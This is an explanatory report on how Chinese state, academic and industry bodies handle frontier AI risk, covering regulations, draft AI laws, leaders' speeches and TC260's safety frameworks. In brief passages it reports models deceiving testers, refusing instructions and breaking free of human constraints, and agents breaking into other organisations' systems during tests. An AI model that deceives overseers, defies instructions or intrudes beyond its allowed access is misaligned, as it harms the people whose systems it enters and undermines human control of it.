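# The Chinese AI safety ecosystem: how state, academic and industry actors coordinate on frontier AI risk

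## The institutions and ideas in place by the end of 2023

The Chinese AI safety ecosystem is the loose collection of Party and government bodies, research institutes, universities, companies and non-profit groups in China that work on severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some write binding rules for companies, while others test models, draft technical standards, do research or represent China at meetings abroad. Several of the most important organizations treat severe harm from AI as a secondary concern. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

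People with official standing in China openly hold different views on catastrophic AI risk. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote this warning in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, but judge that the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth through AI. Researchers at CAICT, a testing institute under the industry ministry, gave loss of control over a future general AI a medium-to-low priority but wanted it monitored over the long term, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that researches AI safety. By contrast, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that keeping AI under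 human control had become the core aim of governance, according to the state newspaper China Daily.

These people also work together. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the laboratory's director chaired a safety working group of the national cybersecurity standards committee in 2026, and a CAICT official was one of the vice-chairs.

### Frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. Concordia AI's survey *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) classed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models but not GPT-3, and all three are now far behind the frontier. The survey also included narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering, and excluded harmless ones, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

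Frontier risk is the severe harm that frontier AI models could cause. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes its two main forms, deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. In misuse, a person with bad intentions might use a model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI system, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

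The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is less settled than the English one. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote an entry on it for *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing and proposed that it apply when a system fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, the definition is broad enough to include a customer-service bot that misreads its instructions, even if its owner can still switch it off.

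Li also drew on international law. Lawyers in that field distinguish a state's "overall control" of an armed group, which includes planning and coordinating its military actions, from "effective control", which requires direct orders for a particular act. Li suggests that both tests apply by analogy when an AI system takes the place of the armed group.

Under the same heading, Li lists the danger of extremists learning from a model how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which English-language writers would usually call misuse. In an official framework, Chinese officials describe this as loss of control over weapons knowledge. A Chinese warning about *shikong* may therefore concern a runaway machine or a leak of dangerous know-how, and readers need the context to tell which.

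### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) causes even more confusion. It means both safety (avoiding accidents and harmful side effects) and security (protection from attacks and political threats), so translators have to choose between them. In July 2024, the Party's leadership called for oversight systems for AI *anquan*. The official English version used "safety", whereas translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security", as Concordia AI pointed out in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

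The regulation on generative AI that China adopted in July 2023 requires providers of chatbots and similar services to carry out an *anquan* assessment. The word can mean safety, which suggests a check on whether the product could hurt its users or the public, or security, which may suggest a check on whether it could disturb the political order. Singer and colleagues found that the assessments concentrate on preventing politically sensitive content. Chinese officials call this aim content security, which means keeping what a model produces within the Party's limits on political and social information.

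Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that researches Chinese media, examined the standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, released in 2025. Developers must guard against 31 listed risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update every month. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standards, includes some that test whether a model recognises advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

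Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek returned stock statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 listed some programmes and included praise for official initiatives. Three answers to one question are little evidence of how the models behave in general.

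Colville cautions against the belief, common among Western researchers, that Chinese and foreign views of AI safety are converging. The caution is fair about present practice, but it doesn't settle what regulators could do with the same procedure. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed out that developers already file safety self-assessments when they enter their models in the CAC's algorithm registry. If officials came to worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, they could ask for tests of that too. Nobody had yet used the registry this way.

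### Who can order, test, advise or pledge

The CAC and the ministries can order a company to act on frontier risk. Research institutes and laboratories can test models, and both they and university centres can advise the officials who give the orders. Companies can make pledges, often through an industry alliance. Standards committees produce mostly voluntary documents, but regulators can base requirements on them.

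| Kind of body | Examples | Answers to | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party organ | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also a state regulator | The Party's central commission for cyberspace | Order |
| Ministry | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); Ministry of Science and Technology | The State Council, China's cabinet | Order, within its field |
| Standards committee | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | The national standards authority, with guidance from the CAC | Draft standards |
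| Research institute under a ministry | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | MIIT | Test and advise |
| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Its government backers | Test and advise; also builds models |
| University centre | Institute for AI International Governance; CISS | Tsinghua University | Advise |
| Industry alliance | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Its members and state backers, with CAICT in a leading role | Gather pledges |
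| Company | Alibaba; DeepSeek | Its owners, and regulators when it launches a model | Pledge; test its own models |
| Social enterprise | Concordia AI | Its own management | Advise, test and convene |

Some Chinese institutions and academics have more influence over AI than their formal powers suggest. CAICT cannot punish companies, but IAPS judged that it probably has considerable influence over the industry because of its role in the AIIA. Academics often bring policy ideas to senior officials, and university presidents are generally Party officials themselves, as Singer and colleagues explain. Xue Lan, for instance, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council and chaired an expert committee for the science ministry. When one person holds several such posts, outside analysts can seldom tell through which one an idea reached policy.

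Much of what English-language readers know about this field comes from Concordia AI's surveys and newsletters. The organisation also tests models, runs conferences and sends staff to international meetings, so it belongs to the community it describes. Its counts and translations are valuable, but its judgements about how fast concern is growing in China are worth checking against other evidence, such as the interviews that Singer, Elmgren and Guest carried out.

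### From the 2021 norms to the 2023 rules

A few leading Chinese experts were voicing worries about advanced AI by 2016, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), which summarizes Concordia AI's first survey of the field. The release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 drew more academics to the subject, but neither of China's two main AI conferences held a dedicated discussion of it until 2023.

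By then, official bodies had published general statements about human control. In voluntary ethics guidelines issued in January 2021, TC260 advised developers to build in failsafe mechanisms and a means of manual intervention, according to *China “standardises” AI ethics*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The committee was building on its 2019 white paper, in which it had raised the possibility that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves.

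That September, the expert committee that Xue chaired issued the better-known text, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. It set out six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and accountability, and 18 more specific ones. Under controllability, the committee wrote that people must have the right to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction or shut down a system at any time. Later writers quote the sentence that follows, "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

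The committee did not explain how control might fail or prescribe a test for it, so the importance of this sentence is easy to overstate. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in its introduction that the committee did not explain how anyone would enforce the norms or mention any punishment for breaking them.

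Regulators, mostly led by the CAC, issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. These rules mainly addressed content security, along with data security. The 2022 regulation, for example, required conspicuous labels on synthetic content. Concordia AI concluded in its 2023 survey that China had built powerful governance tools but was not using them against frontier risks.

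By 2023 officials were also easing their control somewhat. The Party wanted growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns, and the final version of the generative AI regulation was milder than the draft. Regulators gave development and *anquan* equal emphasis in the final text. The State Council also put a national AI law on its work plan in June, and in August a group of scholars published a model law to inform the debate, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* recorded.

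### The year frontier risk became a public subject

China's growing attention to catastrophic risk during 2023 came largely from scientists. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the Shanghai-based outlet Sixth Tone that the momentum came from laboratories and researchers as well as from policy, and named Peking and Tsinghua universities in particular. Concordia AI's count of research papers is consistent with this. Chinese authors produced about six papers a month on frontier safety from the spring of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the six months to May 2024. The count covers only papers on large models and AI for science, so it excludes safety work on smaller systems.

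In May 2023 Chinese academics and industry leaders joined scientists from around the world in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. One signer was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also sits on the national AI governance committee. In October several of China's most prominent AI scientists signed an open letter in Oxford that called for coordinated global action on AI safety. They all signed as individuals, and their signatures did not bind any ministry or company.

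Some of these experts argued for action on an uncertain danger by appealing to "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Chinese concept already familiar to their domestic audience. Concordia AI compares it to the precautionary principle in European policy.

The Chinese government took a position at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British hosts made frontier risk the main subject and invited China despite considerable controversy. Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary. He stressed human control over AI and asked for stronger representation of developing countries, a theme of President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced weeks earlier. Concordia AI and several other non-governmental Chinese institutions also attended, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*.

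China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolved to identify shared risks and build policies in response, each according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could agree to this without changing any domestic rules, so the declaration is weak evidence of its domestic policy. It does show that the government was willing to discuss frontier risk outside the United Nations, even though it normally prefers to work within it.

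Within weeks, China and the United States had announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Shanghai and Guangdong had also published policies on large models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* lists model testing and early warning of AGI risks among the policies' provisions. In December, Tsinghua and a Hong Kong university devoted a session of a governance forum to frontier safety, and Concordia AI chaired the session.

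### What China still lacked

At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced the world's first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. China had none, and Singer and colleagues found no immediate sign of plans for one before June 2024. The announcements gave well-connected Chinese academics something to imitate, and in 2025 they formed a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

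Chinese companies had made no joint safety pledge by the end of 2023; the first came in December 2024. Many had published ethics principles since 2018, but these were general and did not deal with frontier models. The language model evaluations that companies reported mostly tested for truthfulness and toxic content. In its 2023 survey, Concordia AI called the companies' approach to frontier risk largely passive.

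By the end of 2023, loss of control was a known idea in official circles, but China had no national AI safety framework in which a standards body named it as a risk and set out measures against it. CAICT's researchers had discussed it in a November 2023 paper on governing large models, alongside sexist stereotypes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, but few of its technical measures were aimed at frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the standards roadmap that followed a year later.

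## Party leaders, ministries and binding rules

The Party's leaders set the direction of AI policy in China but rarely write the rules. According to Sheehan's guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, almost all of the country's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The Party commissions and the State Council above these agencies give political direction and approval, but usually stay out of the detail. A leader's warning that AI might escape human control therefore puts no new duty on companies until one of the agencies writes it into a rule. Such warnings grew much faster than the rules between 2024 and 2026.

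### What the leaders said and what came of it

For years senior leaders had repeated that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, judged from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control more than technical safety. Premier Li Qiang was more specific in January 2024, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line.

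Six months later the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum and adopted a decision on reform, which included the call for oversight systems for AI *anquan*. On 12 August Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, explained to the state news agency Xinhua what the decision meant for his field. According to Concordia AI, he wanted stronger home-grown models, more computing power and guidance for applications. On *anquan*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. The abuses he named were leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property, none of which is a frontier risk. He interpreted the leadership's general instruction in terms of problems his agency already handled. The CAC's standards committee went further in September with a framework that mentioned loss of control, but companies did not have to follow it.

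In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the seven-person Politburo Standing Committee, warned at Davos of unrestrained competition in AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) treated his warning as the main news of the quarter. In April Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI and called for systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Officials can do more with this than with the old slogan, because an agency can build a monitoring or warning system. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in June that a recent speech by Xi suggested that the academics behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership.

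Emergency-response guidelines had appeared by the autumn, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The standards committee also published a larger version of its framework. The national legislature's plans, however, became vaguer about an AI law. Late in the year, Concordia AI concluded that lawmakers were still considering one but did not treat it as urgent.

Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there. He again called for the monitoring, warning and emergency systems of April 2025, along with laws and regulations, to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (English version, Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). The science ministry's expert committee had used that line in 2021, and Premier Li had said much the same at the 2025 conference, as Concordia AI's *Special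 Edition* on that event recorded. Xi made a new point near the end, saying that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve the measures that guard against *shikong*, or loss of control (Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, 2026).

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. In January he had raised the danger at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Her comments appeared in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's collection of responses to the speech. She doubted that the speech showed worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. But Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks might suggest such worry, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself rather than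 harm from how people use it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted where the phrase appeared as well as what it meant, because leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks or mentioned it only briefly.

State media soon linked the message to more familiar risks. Two days after the speech, Xinhua's commentary on Xi's point about risk, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), gave biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data as examples. The reporters also mentioned preventing uncontrolled AI from harming human welfare, but did not describe how that might happen.

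Judging by the dates, Xi's speech affected the legislative agenda more quickly, probably by strengthening a decision that officials had already taken. In March, the justice minister, He Rong, had promised to speed up work on AI legislation during the year. On 31 July, an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, told a press conference that China would speed up its AI Law, the technology site IT Home reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In August, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

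The starkest warning came in November in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website reran the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter piece drawn from the essay.

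In the Party journal essay, the warning about extinction by AI takes up one sentence of a long paragraph that also covers deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest is about the gap between rich and poor countries and about export controls, which Qing Yuan blames on "individual countries". Because countries cannot yet agree on everything, Qing Yuan advises beginning international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would leave joint action on extinction risk until later.

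Not every Party publication took this line in 2026. In June the theory magazine *Hongqi Wengao* printed essays by three scholars under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). One of them, Yang Jianlei, described AI as a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own, and called panic about machines replacing humans a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement. In February, by contrast, a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi, the scientist who signed the 2023 extinction statement, on why safety should come first in any work on superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts under the heading "Better slow than sorry". Party editors seem to have had room to publish either view, which is a reason not to treat a single essay as the leadership's settled position.

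### Who can turn a signal into a rule

The CAC has the most direct power over AI companies because it runs the system in which they register their models and test them before release. It is also close to the top leadership, as it serves as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now heads. The standards committee, TC260, and the national cybersecurity emergency response team, CNCERT, do much of the technical work under the CAC. Sheehan describes the CAC as a domestic, ideology-focused organisation that spent most of the past five years on content security. Over roughly the last two years, it has also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents.

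The NDRC's power is harder to see. It plans the economy, influences where money goes, and leads the State Council's "AI+" programme to spread AI through industry and public services. After the release of ChatGPT, the leadership apparently also asked it to coordinate AI policy among the ministries, though no public document confirms this. Sheehan had heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs runs a working group for this, but could not verify it. Outsiders can see that since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the agencies that sign the key AI regulations.

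MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI rules and provides technical help through CAICT and the industry standards bodies. Its own field is the use of AI in industry. The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote much of the early policy. In 2023 it became the office of a new Party commission on science and technology, which brought it closer to the leadership as an adviser and funder but took it further from day-to-day regulation. For example, the science ministry had pushed for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT took the lead when the reviews became a final regulation in 2025.

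Of the two security ministries, the Ministry of Public Security runs the police and handles the law-enforcement side of AI regulation. The Ministry of State Security is the intelligence service and takes part in testing for software vulnerabilities that could be used in cyberattacks. Their internal work is the least visible part of the system, and Sheehan warns that accounts of even the better-known rivalries between agencies are partly informed guesswork.

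Although many agencies are involved, it is hard to name one whose job is to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) concluded in June that Beijing still lacked a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risk. According to the briefing, the people who know most about testing advanced models often cannot give orders, while the agencies with that power lack specialised testing staff. It finds the same problem in Washington. In China, this means that a research institute with an alarming test result cannot stop anything unless a ministry is willing to act on it.

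### What a provider must do before launch

The main binding rule is still the generative AI regulation of July 2023. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or laboratory builds for its own use. The heaviest duties apply to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include nearly any popular chatbot.

1. The provider checks its training data. The sources must be lawful, personal information requires consent or another legal basis, and the staff who label data must work from clear written rules.
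2. It tests the model against the official standards, using its bank of test questions. In a sample from the bank, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. From a separate set of questions that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
3. It writes a security self-assessment and submits this to the provincial branch of the CAC, together with supporting material such as the test questions and the list of blocked keywords.
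4. The provincial office reviews the file and may try out the model. It then passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
5. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the provider displays the filing number to users.
6. The provider also enters its algorithm in the CAC's algorithm registry, which has its own form and self-assessment. The deadline for this is ten working days after the service starts.

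A company that builds its product on someone else's approved model completes a shorter registration. After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop the model from producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

Very little of this concerns frontier risk. The data checks in the first step cover privacy, copyright and illegal material. The tests in the second could catch some dangerous answers, for instance if the questions the model should refuse included one about making a weapon. But a refusal test measures how a model responds to an ordinary user rather than what it can do, and a capable model that passes may still help someone who has bypassed its safeguards or retrained it. There is no test for loss of control. The exemption for internal use also matters, because a model could evade its developer's control inside the company before anyone had filed anything.

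The procedure does let officials block a public release in advance, which many governments cannot do. Ng's suggestion that regulators could ask for biological-weapons tests in the same self-assessments depends on this power. Regulators would need to change the questions and find people able to judge the answers. This is a smaller task than creating a licensing system from nothing, but the shortage of expert evaluators would make it difficult to find those people.

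### The Cybersecurity Law and the unfinished AI law

China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026, and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to support AI research, data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. Xinhua presented this as the moment AI entered the national system of cybersecurity law. Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in the article, so it changed little for developers. Its main use may be that agencies that later want to write stricter rules can now cite a national law.

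Scholars have been drafting a dedicated AI law since 2023. The two most active groups are at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, and the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). Ng noted in 2024 that both groups' drafts already had several provisions relevant to frontier safety. A team at Zhejiang University published its own proposal in October 2026.

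The boldest idea is a legal "safety valve" proposed by Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS group. It would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou proposed it in a 2025 essay, summarised by Concordia AI, in response to leading scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He described the present system as a patchwork of broad principles, single-sector rules and low-level regulations, with weak enforcement and unclear authority, and he rejected developing first and regulating later. His proposed law would cover AI systems from design to retirement and restrain public and private bodies from using AI to expand their own power improperly.

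Unlike existing law, this proposal covers development as well as deployment, so it would apply to the internal models that the 2023 regulation leaves out. But it was not the main subject of Zhou's essay, and he treated it as a further step to take after a general law had passed. He also admitted that Chinese legal scholars disagreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

Both groups gave extreme risk more space in early 2026. CASS published an outline of ten changes for version 4.0 of its model law. One would require developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, to monitor and assess risks. They would also have to take technical measures against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or by cascading failures, in which one breakdown sets off others. Another change would apply the same duties to AI agents. CUPL's scholars published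 a list of ten research topics, arguing that risks shift from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme" as AI becomes more capable. They wanted technical safety standards, warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Concordia AI thought such provisions had become more likely to appear in a national law, if China passed one.

Until the summer, it was uncertain whether China would have a dedicated AI law. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of the CUPL draft, had argued in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* that the legislative plans of 2025 were vaguer because lawmakers had changed their method, not because they had lost interest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported this argument, according to which lawmakers could adapt the whole legal system to AI piece by piece, for example by adding driver-assistance technology to the road traffic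 law. China's foreign policy also suggested delay. In 2026 it signed the Carolina Principles, a text on emerging technologies agreed by ministers of the G20 group of large economies. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* pointed out that the principles discourage AI-specific legislation, though they allow new laws for problems that existing ones do not cover.

The NDRC gave a firmer answer on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its innovation department, told a press conference that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation on AI to provide the main structure of an AI legal system. It would also legislate faster on data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI. Wang gave no date for a national law devoted to AI, which China still lacked, as the business news outlet Caixin noted in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

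Wang's other remarks show what officials at the planning agency want such a law to do. Wang promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, and asked developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Wang also promised transition periods and guidance to lighten the burden on companies, and regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try out products under supervision with looser rules. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), from the news site Phoenix, linked the timing to incidents that American companies disclosed earlier in the year, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Wang mentioned such incidents too. According to Sina Finance's report, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang said that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone, and that a Chinese model had helped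 deal with an international emergency. The model was probably GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.AI. The American platform Hugging Face used it to analyse an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July.

### How scholars' drafts reach officials

A scholar's draft law has no legal standing in China. The government writes its own bill, and a university's draft can at most influence the people who write it. Some channels for that influence are public. Zhang's essays appeared in newspapers that officials read, and state media widely shared CUPL's list of research topics. Many of the outside experts CUPL invited to help with its drafting also helped write the CASS model law, so officials who consult either group are more likely to hear about extreme risk. Other channels, such as expert meetings and internal reports, are private, so outsiders have little to examine.

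Similar wording is not enough to show whether scholars influenced party leaders. The CASS outline calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in almost the same words that Xi used in Shanghai a few months later. But Xi had already used them at the Politburo session in April 2025, so the scholars may have been adopting the leadership's language, as Chinese scholars who want a hearing usually do. The phrase could also have originated with an expert who briefed the Politburo.

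Outside observers disagree about how much influence the academics have. The Carnegie Endowment thought that they might be shaping the leadership's ideas. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) found that many academic debates seemed to have limited effect on policy, and that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules. Both could be right, since persuading a leader to mention a danger is easier than persuading a ministry to regulate it. The legislation the NDRC promised will be a better test of the academics' influence. Wang's reported remarks in November overlapped with the scholars' drafts on life-cycle safety standards, but did not mention a power to suspend development.

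### Political control and the speed of adoption

Some evidence suggests that China's leadership weighs political control against the speed of AI adoption, and gives frontier risk a much lower priority than either. People outside China often see its AI policy as a contest between safety and speed, but that description fits this evidence less well.

The history of the regulators supports this description. According to Sheehan, China eased control in 2023 in large part because ChatGPT had caused alarm at how far the country was behind the United States, and the NDRC gained influence over AI policy as a result. That same year, a new National Data Administration under the NDRC took over some of the CAC's authority over data, with orders to put data to economic use. These changes adjusted the balance between control and growth and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

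The adoption targets fit the same pattern. In its AI+ plan of August 2025, the State Council aims for a usage rate above 70% for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and above 90% by 2030. Nobody has set a comparable target for testing dangerous capabilities. At the November press conference where Wang promised faster legislation, the NDRC also promised more detailed AI+ plans for key industries, as the newspaper *Securities Times* reported in *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026).

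Political control also affects how much disagreement outsiders see. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argued that China's public debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". If that is correct, the shortage of open opposition to rapid adoption is weak evidence of what Chinese citizens think of the risks. Published warnings are also harder to interpret, since editors choose which ones may appear.

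A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, complicates this argument. Chen warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security, according to The Straits Times. AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure are a frontier risk and have nothing to do with what chatbots say about the Party, though a sceptic will see his warning as ordinary national security thinking about a foreign threat. Fear of such attacks gives Chen a motive to want strong safeguards on other countries' models, but that doesn't mean he wants them on Chinese ones.

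The CAC's and the NDRC's own recent actions are better evidence against the control-and-speed reading. The CAC has published on its website an expert's explanation that guarding against loss of control means guarding against threats to human survival, and its joint guidelines on AI agents, from May 2026, list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The NDRC has the strongest interest in rapid adoption, yet one of its officials announced life-cycle safety standards and asked companies to disclose incidents. The planning agency would have had little reason to do this if safety meant only content security.

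Lu offers an explanation in DigiChina's forum that fits the sequence of events. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate only the applications. As the models approached the frontier, officials had to face the problem themselves and could gain credibility abroad by addressing it. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to have practical results soon, most likely more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

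"Controllable" can mean that the Party controls the content, that China controls the technology, or that people control the machine, and Chinese leaders have seldom had to say which. Arcesati reads an essay published in the Party's top theory journal on the eve of Xi's speech as pointing to a broad idea of human control, one that includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Leaders who think this way may see no sharp line between political control and safety, and could tighten both at once.

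Judging by the record so far, control and speed explain the binding rules well but the official agenda of late 2026 much less well.

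## How the cybersecurity standards committee defines AI risks

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the fullest official Chinese account of frontier risk. Every September since 2024, it has released a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and recommends ways to address them. The framework is voluntary, but regulators, research institutes and companies write it together, so changes in its wording are reasonable evidence of what these groups have come to accept as a risk.

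### Who writes the frameworks

The CAC guides the drafting, and all three frameworks came out during its annual Cybersecurity Week. CNCERT, the emergency response team under the CAC, was in charge of the drafting in 2025, according to the official announcement that Geopolitechs translated. The notice for the 2026 version, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), instead names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. It gives no reason for the change and does not name the other institutes and companies that took part, so CNCERT may have taken part again.

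Sheehan and Singer found that the contributors acknowledged in version 2.0 included the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. In January 2026 the TC260 secretariat released a less prominent document, a draft practice guide with general rules for using AI safely, which names 22 drafting organisations on its first page. They include the data centres of the education and emergency ministries, two of the largest state banks, CNCERT, and several government institutes that test software for security flaws, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and the video company Kuaishou. Organisations that represent hospitals, schools and banks took part in the drafting, probably because those institutions will use AI systems they did not build.

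Such a list cannot show who argued for what. A clause may be weak because the companies resisted a stronger one, or because the engineers did not know how to write one.

Some of the same institutions also publish commentary on the frameworks. After version 1.0 appeared, a journal overseen by the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a government testing body, published four commentaries on it. Contributors included researchers from the centre, a standards institute and the Zhongguancun Laboratory, all of which later helped draft the January 2026 guide. According to Concordia AI, the Zhongguancun researchers described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and cited warnings by Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner. Some of the committee's regular contributors were therefore concerned about extreme risk from the beginning, even though the recommended measures dealt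 mostly with other things.

### What changed from version to version

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Inherent and application risks | Adds derivative risks to society and the environment | Same three, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk: AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | A governing principle on preventing it; sudden "leaps" in intelligence | Also a present flaw: models that deceive testers or refuse instructions |
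| Weapons and cyberattacks | Non-experts need less skill to make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | A heading for cyberattacks, including those an agent starts by itself |
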